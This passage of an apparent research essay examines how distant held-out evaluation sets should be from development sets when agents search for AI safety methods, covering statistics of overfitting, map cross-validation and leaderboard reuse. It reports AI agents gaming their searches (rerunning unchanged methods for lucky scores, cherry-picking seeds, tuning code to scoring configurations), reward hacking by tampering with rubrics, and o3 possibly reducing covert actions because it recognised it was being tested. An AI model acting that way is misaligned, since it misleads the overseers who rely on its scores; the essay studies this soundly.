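# How far held-out evaluation sets should lie from development sets when safety methods are found by automated search

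## What near and far held-out sets are

Held-out evaluation means testing a method on material that played no part in developing it. Some AI safety researchers now develop methods by automated search, a loop in which AI agents or an evolutionary program propose candidate methods, run them, score them and keep the best, often out of hundreds. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a search in which nine agents raised the score on a problem of supervising strong models with weak ones from 0.23, the best that two human researchers had managed, to 0.97 out of 1. The winning method is chosen for its high score on whatever the search optimised, so someone still has to decide what else to test it on and check whether it works there.

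Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a loop of this kind on ten failures of small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, and sent the trained model to a separate program that scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score went onto the leaderboard and the next round began. Nine of the ten runs tried more than 150 methods each.

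*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Over 20 rounds, *SHE* (2026) evolves a safety harness, which consists of the rules, memory and tool policy around an AI agent.

The development set is all the material whose scores feed back into the search: the data, the attacks, and the models on which the search tries its candidates. A held-out set is material kept outside that loop and used to check the methods the search produces. Hiding the benchmark items from the agents does not make a development set held-out. Chen and colleagues' agents never saw a test item, and the paper argues that they therefore could not overfit a benchmark. The agents could not copy the items, but they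 did see scores, and choosing the top of a leaderboard favours methods that happen to suit those particular items. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the winning score as biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations.

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize most existing benchmarks for research agents because they score a discovered algorithm on the test portion of the same datasets the agent used to develop it. Their system hides whole datasets from the agent. For example, an agent might develop a loss function for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the evaluators then use it to train a new classifier on CIFAR-100. The system generates the code for the hidden part only after the search has finished. Algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones the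 agents had worked with.

A near held-out set consists of new seeds or new samples from the same source as the development set. A far held-out set consists of material of a kind absent from the development set, such as another type of task, another family of attacks or another family of models. A family is a group of tasks, attacks or models that share an origin or a mechanism, so that results inside the group resemble each other: jailbreaks that all work through role-play, for instance, or one developer's models in several sizes. ("Near" and "far" have another established use, in detecting inputs unlike the training data, where *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, treats wolves as near to dogs and keeps "far" for classes distant in meaning.)

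Held-out material becomes a selection set once somebody uses it to choose among finished candidates, and the chosen candidate's score on it is then no longer an unbiased measure of its performance. A final test is held-out material that nobody has used to choose anything.

### The axes

Held-out material can differ from the development set in at least nine respects, or axes. In rough order of distance:

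1. Seed, the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between probes that differed only in their initialisation, so a single good probe may be a lucky draw.
2. Sample: new items from the same source, such as fresh harmful requests from the benchmark on which the search tuned a refusal method.
3. Scenario: new situations within one benchmark. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues ran the search on some of the text-adventure games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark and held out others.
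4. Dataset. The same team developed methods against hallucination on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, then tested them on SummEdits, a separate collection that checks whether summaries are consistent with their sources.
5. Task format. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions that someone has smuggled into its data, they held out InjecAgent, in which the model acts as an agent with tools.
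6. Attack family. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary attack requests and kept jailbreaks and automated red teaming for the test alone.
7. Model size. A method against deception that the search found on Gemma-2-2B went on to a test on Gemma-2-9B, a model 4.5 times as large.
8. Model family. The harness in *SHE* evolved around DeepSeek-V3.2 and then ran, without further evolution, around Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, which come from other developers.
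9. Scorer. Chen and colleagues also tested with Petri, an audit in which one language model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

The order is rough. A change of scorer can be tiny, as when a second judge rereads the same transcripts, or it can bring new scenarios and a new format, as with Petri. Real held-out sets usually differ from development sets along more than one axis. StrongREJECT, the set that Chen and colleagues held out for jailbreaks, combines an unseen jailbreak family with a different kind of grader. To test a larger model on the same failure, they replaced a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, which changes both size and family. If a method fails on a set like that, nobody can tell from the score alone which change was responsible.

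### Why distance is not one scale

A held-out set can be far from the development set on one axis and close on the others, so adding the axes into a single distance hides where the set differs. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives an example. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three, four and five tines. A six-tined fork in the same metal, at the same angles and in the same light, lies outside the training data only in its number of tines, but the network may well get it wrong. The post compares this to a bay, which has land on most sides. Training on three and five tines and testing on four is more like a lake, because training data surround the gap.

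Researchers have not found a common unit of distance either. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers that test generalisation in language processing and needed five axes to classify the experiments. The axes are nominal, meaning that their categories have no order, so an experiment's positions on them can't be added up into a single distance. Even for images, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the amount of "out-of-distributioness" as inherently hard to define.

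The important question about a held-out set is whether it still contains the patterns that the search could have exploited. A shortcut is a pattern that raises the score without the ability or behaviour the score is meant to measure. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures equally well by shape, number of white pixels or location. No number of new pictures from the same source can show which rule the network learned, because all three rules still work on them. The network had learned location, and it fell to guessing when the experimenters broke the link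 between location and class.

Suppose the experimenters had randomised only the size of the objects. That shift would have caught a network that counts pixels, but this network would have passed because its problem was with location. The held-out set would have been far from the development set in object size but near it in location.

The same thing happens with real searches. On mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the data also scored well on test questions from a different distribution, because those questions contained the same patterns. But a change that looks trivial can also break a method. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, an agent that topped the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP reached user profiles by adding a hard-coded ending to the site's address. Testing it on another profile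 task on the same site would not reveal the hard-coding, but a redesign of the site's addresses would break it, even though no human user would notice the change.

A held-out set can also be so far from the development set that it tests something else. Chen and colleagues required their held-out benchmarks to come from a different distribution but to probe the same mechanism, meaning the cause of the failure rather than the setting in which it appears. In their example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because it was instructed to are both deceptive, but a remedy for one may not affect the other. Failure on instructed lying would therefore be weak evidence about whether a remedy for lying under pressure had generalised.

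### Splitting the drop in two

With a near set and a far set side by side, the fall from the development score to the far score splits into two parts:

development − far = (development − near) + (near − far)

The development − near part of the gap reflects fitting to particular samples and lucky selection, because new samples from the same source share the regularities of the development set but not its accidents. The near − far part reflects dependence on the kind of material.

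Raw scores from different benchmarks do not subtract cleanly, because one benchmark may simply be harder for every model. It is better to subtract a measure such as headroom closed, which Chen and colleagues use: the method's gain over the untrained model, divided by the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the headroom. (This helps without curing the problem, since half the headroom may be harder to close on one benchmark than on another.)

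Take some invented numbers. Method A closes 0.80 of the headroom on the development set, 0.74 on the near set and 0.45 on the far set. It has lost 0.35 in all:

0.80 − 0.45 = (0.80 − 0.74) + (0.74 − 0.45) = 0.06 + 0.29

Most of Method A's loss comes from the change in kind. Method B, also hypothetical, scores 0.80 on the development set, 0.50 on the near set and 0.45 on the far set. It loses the same 0.35 overall, but 0.30 of that is lost between the development and near sets. Nearly all of its apparent advantage came from fitting and luck, and what remained carried over rather well to the far set. Someone with only the development and far scores could not tell A from B. Adding more samples of the same kind to the search might fix B but would do little for A.

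The precedent for this sum is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which splits the difference between an old and a new test score into three terms. The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models on the old test set, the distribution gap from systematic differences between the two sets, and the generalisation gap from random sampling of the new one. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set that was meant to be a near set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, including the photo website and the instructions for labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while sampling error on the 10,000 images was about one point.

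Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder. A decade of tuning on the same original images could have caused overfitting, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and the later, better models, which had had the most opportunity to overfit, lost slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones. The difference between development and near scores can therefore include the effect of an accidental change in the kind of data, so the safest near set is a random part of the original pool, set aside before the search starts.

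Their result is reassuring about human researchers and a popular benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can resubmit as often as they like. Among 1,601 methods, Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating, 26 of which were agents rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

### The dilemma

Scores on near held-out sets are easy to interpret. If a method does well on the development set but badly on a random part of the same pool, there are few possible explanations, and all of them count against the method. But success supports only the narrow claim that the method works on more data from that pool, and safety methods are deployed on data that differs from it.

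Scores on far sets bear on the claim people want to make, but they are noisier than scores on near sets because results within a family are correlated and a far set rarely contains many families. Both passes and failures on far sets are also ambiguous.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows that a failure on far evaluations can have several explanations. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, trained another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third no such documents. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. On more distant chat evaluations, the two document-trained copies mostly scored alike, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples behaved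 better. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. The far scores could mean that the effect is narrow, that there were too few documents, or that the documents came at the wrong stage of training. OpenAI raises the last two as possibilities.

A pass can be just as hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports on training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The training used a narrow set of environments, and the test used 26 evaluations that differed from them in several ways. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, which on its face is a very good result on a far set. But the share of samples in which the model reasoned about being evaluated also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%, and further experiments showed that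 such reasoning itself makes covert actions rarer. Some of the fall may therefore come from the model recognising that it was being tested, though Apollo Research does not know how much.

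## Choosing the distance from the safety claim

How far a held-out set should lie from the development set depends on the safety claim the test is meant to support. The first step is therefore to write that claim as one sentence, naming the models the method will run on, the tasks those models will do, the attacks they will face and the period the claim covers. The held-out set should then differ from the development set on every axis where the method's use will differ from its development.

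In an invented example, a search finds a training method that makes a 2-billion-parameter model resist prompt injection. The agents scored their candidates on benchmarks that hide an instruction in a passage of text. The company behind the search wants to claim that, for the next year, its email assistant, which runs on the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, will ignore instructions that strangers hide in the messages it reads. This claim covers conditions that the search did not test. The model is larger, and the company will have to train it afresh with a new seed. The benchmarks did not contain email. The task format also differs, because the assistant can send and delete messages, and strangers will have a year to think of new attacks. The model family is the same, though, so the company can skip testing other developers' models and spend the effort elsewhere.

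Writing out the safety claim tends to reveal conditions that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues note that they did not check whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often keep training a model after fixing one fault, and a claim about the model they release covers that later training too. The claim may also say that the fix works "without making the model worse at anything else". Chen and colleagues' search could reject a candidate for its scores on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so those benchmarks were part of the development set. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, each time by too little to trigger rejection. A general claim about preserved abilities needs ability tests that the search did not use to reject candidates.

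The table gives five common claims and the least distance that each one needs.

| Claim | What differs between development and use | Least distance for the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| It works on this model and this traffic | The individual items | New items drawn at random from the same traffic, plus new seeds if anyone will retrain the model |
| It works on this model in new kinds of work | Dataset, and often task format | Whole datasets, and at least one task format, that the search never scored |
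| It works on the next, larger model | Model size, and usually part of the training recipe | A larger model on which the search never tried a candidate, plus another model family if the recipe may change a lot |
| It works against attacks not yet invented | Attack family | Whole attack families, including the newest ones known |
| It stops the failure whatever the cause | Mechanism | A separate benchmark for each known cause |

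The distances in the table are minimums. If a method fails at the stated distance, its safety claim fails, but passing shows only that it can handle the easiest test relevant to that claim. Results for one row also don't carry over to another, so good results against unseen attacks are no evidence about larger models. The email assistant needs all the tests in the second, third and fourth rows.

A team that can't run all of these tests can narrow its safety claim. If it has no second model to test on, for example, it can leave the next model out of the claim and say so. The narrower claim is still a good result.

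### Matching the test to the use

The table identifies the axes but doesn't specify how far to go along each one. Some researchers in other fields argue for a matching principle, under which the test material should be about as far from the development data as the material encountered in use will be.

A more distant evaluation set is not always better. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful requests that resemble its development data and 60% of those that don't. If 95% of the harmful requests in use resemble the development data, the probe will catch 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. A near set would give an estimate of 99% and a far set 60%, so neither would match the average. But the average may not be what matters. If someone deliberately writes unfamiliar requests, the probe will catch only 60% of them, so researchers have to state whether their safety claim is about the typical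 request or the hardest one.

Drug chemists have compared scores on test sets at different distances with how well their models predicted later results. These models predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it will act on a biological target, and they are tested on molecules left out of training. Sheridan (2013) tried three ways of choosing those molecules: random selection; a version of leave-class-out, which keeps whole classes of molecules out of training; and a time split, which trains on earlier molecules and tests on later ones. Sheridan compared the R² from each, a measure of agreement between predicted and measured activity, with the R² of true prospective prediction. Random selection gave an R² that was too high, leave-class-out gave one that was too low, and the time split came closest. Sheridan recommends using the time split in addition to random selection, which amounts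 to reporting a near score and a matched one.

This is because chemists design later molecules using what they learned from earlier ones, as *SIMPD* (2023) explains. The next molecule is therefore a modified version of the last few. It differs more from the existing molecules than a random draw from them would, but much less than a molecule from an unrelated class.

Public chemical data rarely record the order in which a project made its molecules, so *SIMPD* describes a way to simulate a split between early and late molecules. Its developers measured how late molecules differed from early ones in more than 130 Novartis drug projects and turned the differences into targets. For example, the median test molecule should have 3.1 more heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) than the median training molecule. A genetic algorithm then searches for a test set, made up of a fifth of the dataset's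 molecules, that meets these targets. On projects whose real order was known, the simulated splits were generally better than random or similarity-based splits at predicting how models would do on the real time split.

A safety team could borrow the idea by measuring how much last year's traffic or attacks differed from those of the year before, then building a held-out set that differs from the development set by a similar amount. This assumes that the next shift will resemble the last one. That assumption is reasonable for chemists improving a molecule step by step, but it is weaker for AI because a new kind of product can change the traffic within months.

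*SIMPD* also points out that an overly easy test leads people to use a model that doesn't work, and an overly hard one leads them to reject a model that would have helped. In safety work the second error is easy to miss because rejecting a method feels cautious.

### The dispute over maps

Scientists who make environmental maps have argued about test distance for years, and some have automated the matching. A typical team measures a quantity such as forest biomass at a few hundred places, trains a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and uses the model to fill in the rest of the map. The team holds out some of the measured places to estimate the map's accuracy. But nearby places tend to be alike, so a place held out at random is often very similar to one in the training data.

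Several groups therefore turned to spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole blocks of territory or excludes all training points within some radius of each test point. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a biomass map of central Africa by Ploton and colleagues whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on how it was evaluated. For a global map of nematode worms, random validation gave 0.46 and spatial validation gave 0.19.

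Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the spatial methods overcorrect. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre piece of the Amazon basin as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then trained a model on 500 grid cells drawn from the map, estimated its error by several methods and compared the estimates with the real error. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

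Ordinary random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly when the cells were spread evenly or randomly across the area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, with an exclusion radius of 350 kilometres, overestimated the error. The version that excludes training points within a circle around each test point did so severely under every pattern. It tests the model only on places far from any training point, although much of the map is close to one.

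Wadoux and colleagues conclude that "the only sound way to validate a map" is to use a probability sample, which means drawing new test places so that every place in the territory has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The estimate of the map's accuracy is then unbiased however much neighbouring places resemble each other.

This applies directly to the first row of the table. A developer with a deployed model can score the method on conversations drawn at random from its logs, and then doesn't have to choose a distance. The logs predate the method, and users may behave differently once it is in place, but even a cleverly built benchmark is unlikely to be closer to the conversations the method will handle.

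Most mapmakers can't collect more measurements to test their maps, and most safety claims are about something that has not happened yet. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave‐One‐Out Cross‐Validation for map validation*, offer a method for people who have to reuse their training data for testing. It aims to make the test neither easier nor harder than the map's actual use. They measure the distance from every place the map will cover to the nearest training point. They then choose the training data for each test so that the test points have about the same spread of distances to their nearest training points.

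Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, put a number on the mismatch. Let G_use(r) be the share of places on the map that have a training point within distance r, and G_test(r) the share of test points that do. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

If W is zero, the test distances and the distances in use have the same distribution. The code in *Nearest neighbor distance matching (NNDM) cross-validation*, a module for the statistical language R, reduces the mismatch as follows:

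1. Begin with leave-one-out validation, which tests on each measured place in turn after training on all the others.
2. List the distance from every place on the map to its nearest measured place, and the distance from every measured place to its nearest measured neighbour.
3. Take the shortest distance in the second list as r. Work out what share of the test places would have a training neighbour within r if one of them lost its neighbour, and compare this with the share of map places that have a measured place within r.
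4. If the test share is at least as large, delete that neighbour from the training data for that one test place, update the list and repeat step 3.
5. Otherwise move on to the next longer distance. Stop at a preset range, and by default delete no more once a test place is down to half of the data.

Suppose four weather stations stand along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 10 and 11. The model has to predict the temperature in four villages at kilometres 12, 19, 20 and 21. These villages are 1, 8, 9 and 10 kilometres from the nearest station. Under leave-one-out validation, every station has another station 1 kilometre away, so the test is much too easy, and W is 6 kilometres.

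The algorithm starts with the station at kilometre 0 and deletes its neighbour at kilometre 1, which leaves the nearest training station 10 kilometres away. It does the same for the stations at kilometres 1 and 10, leaving each 9 kilometres from its nearest training station. The deletions then stop, because one station in four still has a neighbour within a kilometre, and so does one village in four. The test distances are now 1, 9, 9 and 10 kilometres, and W has fallen to 0.25.

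Holding out each pair of stations as a block would have given distances of 9, 9, 10 and 10 and a W of 2.5. Blocking makes every test hard, including the one that should be easy.

In simulations by Milà and colleagues, plain leave-one-out worked when neighbouring places stopped resembling each other within a short distance, or when the samples lay at random across the mapped area. Removing the training points within a circle around each test point worked for maps of new areas but generally overestimated the error within the sampled area. Distance matching gave reliable estimates in every scenario they tested.

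Milà (2026), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, applies the method to real data from Spain. The 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly, so the algorithm deletes almost nothing and R² is 0.91 with or without matching. The 124 stations for fine-particle air pollution are clustered in certain regions, and matching lowers R² from 0.35 to 0.19. Nobody knows the pollution map's true accuracy, so this example can't prove that 0.19 is right.

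The better evidence comes from simulations, where the true accuracy is known. In the *kNNDM CV* study, Linnenbrink and colleagues included badly matched splits as well as good ones and measured how far each split's estimate was from the true accuracy. The error increased with W, which explained at least 60% of the variation in its size. This supports the matching principle itself, independently of the particular algorithm.

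### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

The algorithm requires the area the map will cover as an input. A mapmaker knows this area before taking any measurements, because the map's boundaries are set in advance. For the third and fourth rows of the table, G_use is unknown because nobody can list next year's attacks or sample from models that don't exist yet, so there is nothing to match.

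Spatial studies can also measure distance in kilometres, but safety evaluations have no equivalent. Milà describes versions of the method that measure distance between the predictor values of two places, such as climate or population density, and calls them experimental. A safety team could similarly measure distances between texts, but two texts that look very different may still share the shortcut that a safety method exploits.

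Even a mapmaker with a perfect list can get an estimate that is too optimistic. In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment and added a case in which the model has to predict a new region. Matching gave reliable estimates in their other cases, but in this one both matching and spatial validation were too optimistic, even though they had put the test points much further from the training points than random splitting does. All the test points still came from the old region, so no way of splitting them could reproduce conditions found only in the new one.

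I expect the same is true of safety tests. Holding out one attack family in five simulates new attacks with ones people have already thought of, so a score on such a set is better read as a probable ceiling on performance against really new attacks than as a central estimate.

 Anyone who quotes it should add that the real figure could be a good deal lower.

Linnenbrink and colleagues' remedy is to report accuracy only within an "area of applicability", the range of conditions covered in the model's training and validation. Validation estimates matched the true error better within that range. A safety claim can be limited in the same way. The email company could promise resistance to injection "until we change the base model, or until we see a kind of attack that our held-out set did not include", and test again when either happens.

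A time split like Sheridan's comes closest to sampling the future. The team freezes the development material at some date and tests on attacks and models that appeared later. Automated search makes this harder than it is in chemistry, because the agents may already know the later material. Chen and colleagues let their agents search the web before each proposal. With agents like these, a time split only works if the test material is newer than anything in their training data and they can't look it up. Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it, and no choice of date removes that problem.

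### How far is too far

How a method will be used determines the minimum distance between the development and held-out sets. The maximum depends on the mechanism, which is why Chen and colleagues required held-out sets to involve the same mechanism as the development sets but a different distribution. The different distribution must come from a new domain or new scenarios, so that a method cannot pass by memorising the old ones.

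For deception, the search used MASK, a benchmark in which a model is pressured to say something it knows is false. The team held out DeceptionBench, which also pressures the model to deceive, but in a different setting and with a new kind of incentive. They chose it over a test of lying on instruction because that counts as a separate mechanism.

Their held-out benchmarks test three kinds of generalisation, along the scenario, dataset and task-format axes:

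- Scenario: for privacy violations, the search optimised on PrivaCI-Bench among others, and the team held out the part that deals with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.
- Domain, their name for a new dataset: for models that conceal their uncertainty, the team held out a set of science questions called SciQ.
- Format: for social bias, the search worked on reference letters, professional biographies and a test of racial stereotypes, and the held-out task was a story scene with two people in it.

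Six of the ten held-out benchmarks change only the domain, and two change the scenario. The other two, for social bias and prompt injection, change both format and domain, so the study can't isolate the effect of changing the format.

The same-mechanism criterion is sensible, but it depends on somebody's judgement about what counts as one mechanism. For reward hacking, the search used tasks such as tampering with a grading rubric, and the held-out test was a set of text-adventure choices between reward and ethics. Whether these share a mechanism is debatable, because a model that edits its own rubric is cheating on a measure of its work, whereas a model that picks the ruthless option in a game may just be playing to win.

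If a method fails on the held-out set, its developers can excuse the failure afterwards by saying that the set tested another mechanism. They can guard against this by naming the mechanism and choosing the set before the search begins, and then counting any failure on that set against the method. It would also help to check beforehand that scores on the two benchmarks are correlated, for example by trying a few known remedies on both.

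A more basic objection is that users don't care about mechanisms. It makes no difference to a deceived user whether the model lied because it was instructed to or because it was under pressure, and a deployed safety method will have to handle both. If the method is advertised as reducing deception, a held-out set that covers only one cause is too close to the development set, however different its scenarios are.

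The objection is right about that product description, but it doesn't follow that every held-out set should use a different mechanism from the development set. A same-mechanism set supports the claim that the method reduces lying under pressure in settings the search never scored. A set with another mechanism tests the broader claim that the method reduces lying whether pressure or an instruction causes it. Failure on the second set refutes the broad claim but not the narrow one. The two scores should stay separate, because an average would hide the fact that a method works very well for one cause and not at all for the other.

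Transfer to another mechanism is not always desirable. People have good reasons to ask a model to lie, such as having it play a villain in a story or bluff in a game, and a remedy that stopped this would make the model less useful. Developers have to decide what they want the model to do in such cases before they can tell whether a change in the score is a success.

A team that does need the broad claim can treat mechanisms the way Chen and colleagues treated datasets, by putting several in the development set and holding out all of another. The evaluation will still miss undiscovered failures, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, have no benchmarks. If the team knows of only four mechanisms and holds out one, it tests only once whether its method carries over to a new mechanism, even if the held-out benchmark contains thousands of prompts.

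## What distance costs in statistical certainty

The number of prompts in a held-out set can be a poor guide to the precision of its score. It is a good guide for a near set, where more prompts are easy to produce, but families are scarce, and the precision of a far set's score depends mostly on how many of them it includes.

### Near sets

Suppose a team has one finished method and scores it on N items drawn independently from the same source as the development set. Each item gets a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average is likely to be from the method's true average over that source. With probability at least 1 − β, the error is at most

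ε = √( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

For 1,000 items and β = 0.05, this error is about 0.043, so a measured score of 0.80 means a true score between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

The team might instead score 1,600 finished methods on the same 1,000 items and report the best. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly that many across all ten failures. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the usual correction. The chance that at least one of the 1,600 estimates is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the 1,600 individual chances. This union bound replaces the 2 in the formula with 3,200. The error rises to about 0.074, and bringing it back to 0.043 would take 3,000 items. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of methods, even a million methods would raise the error only to 0.094.

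These figures are limits on the error, and the average error is smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true gain on average, when the set used for selection is fresh:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. The factor κ is the average height of the largest of K draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. For 150 candidates it is about 2.65. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.02 and half of their variance is noise, the winner's gain is overstated by 0.5 × 0.02 × 2.65, or about 0.027. If the candidates are all equally good, h² is zero and the overstatement doubles. (Seeds can be lucky too, and agents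 in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong search cherry-picked them.)

A rule that accepts any candidate with a positive measured gain has a similar problem when most candidates are harmful. If a change lowers the true score by 0.01 and the measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, the change will look helpful about one time in six. In those cases the measurement is too high by 0.015 on average, so the loop adopts a harmful change and records an improvement of about 0.005.

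### What feedback does to the guarantee

The correction for 1,600 methods works only if someone could have listed them all before seeing any scores. In an automated search, each new method depends on earlier scores, and therefore on the particular items in the set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the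 held-out half. For a classifier fixed in advance, the error on 10,000 records would very likely be below 1.4 percentage points. Even a union bound over all 10,000 variables and the final classifier would allow only 2.5 points. The actual error was over 13 points because the analyst used the held-out half both to choose the variables and to score the classifier.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no training data. The attacker submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote among them. Each surviving set agrees with the N hidden answers slightly too often, by an amount on the order of 1/√N. Voting adds up these advantages, so the final score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/N). When they ran the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, its score rose steadily on those labels but stayed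 at chance on 8,000 others.

A guarantee for this situation has to count the information that the search receives. If the search gets k bits of feedback, meaning k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers it could have seen. Apart from randomness unrelated to the test items, each sequence leads to a method that someone could have worked out beforehand, so a union bound over all the sequences is valid. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that with probability 1 − β the measured score overstates the true one by at most

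r = √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2N) )

With k = 0, this is the formula for a single fixed method. The table shows how quickly it grows on a set of 1,000 items.

| What the search learns from the set | Largest likely error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the team tests one method | 0.043 |
| Nothing, and the team picks the best of 1,600 fixed methods | 0.074 |
| One bit after each of 150 methods | 0.23 |
| One bit after each of 1,600 methods | 0.75 |
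| The full score after each of 300 methods | More than 1, so no guarantee |

The last row follows because a score on 1,000 pass-or-fail items can take 1,001 values, which amounts to about ten bits each time.

Gallego also shows that a better proof can't remove the growth with √(k/N). The demonstration assumes that a candidate can recognise which kind of test item it is facing and do better on some kinds than on others. By comparing pairs of candidates, a search can find out which kinds happen to be overrepresented in the set and favour those. On a set of 48 items of 12 kinds, six comparisons are guaranteed to inflate the expected score by about 3 points out of 100 without changing the true score. In simulation, the inflation was 14 points.

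Gallego found language models writing such candidates unprompted. In searches for faster graphics-chip programs, 16 of the 53 programs that showed gains on the development configurations did not keep them on a held-out one. The most common cause was that the model had tuned the program to the configurations used to score it during the search.

### Giving the search less information

One remedy is to release fewer scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder compares each submission with the best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to the size of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the submission didn't clearly beat it. There can't be many releases, because scores can only rise from 0 to 1 in steps at least as large as the margin. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of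 submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

Dwork and colleagues' version, Thresholdout, gives the analyst the training score if it is within a threshold of the held-out score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting. When 20 of the variables were informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

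A search with several agents needs one Ladder for all of them. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents with separate Ladders and a shared notebook would therefore need about five times as many items as one agent.

A set that is queried during the search is still a development set, and these mechanisms only delay the point at which its results become unreliable. If a team can keep a near set completely out of the search and test one method on it at the end, the 0.043 figure applies again.

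### Why reused test sets hold up so well

Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from repeated use of ImageNet, and a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little there either. By these formulas, most machine-learning benchmarks should have become unreliable long ago, because thousands of researchers have tuned their models on them and published every score.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unintentionally behave like the Ladder. If they use a test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, they get very little information from it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation on AI agents, that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may have looked at hundreds of scores, but the resulting method can often be described as something like "this architecture,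 that optimiser, a larger batch". There are few short descriptions, so few methods could have come out of the search, and a union bound over them is small.

Agents make it possible to test this because a fresh copy knows nothing of an earlier run. The experiment used three roles, all played by Anthropic's Claude Opus model:

1. An explorer searched for a good model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its score on a validation set, which in this case was the development set.
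2. Each time the explorer reached a new best, a compressor read its notes and code and described the method in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32.
3. A fresh "reproducer" received the description and the training data. It had no access to the validation set, the explorer's code or its notes, and its instructions ruled out any tuning.

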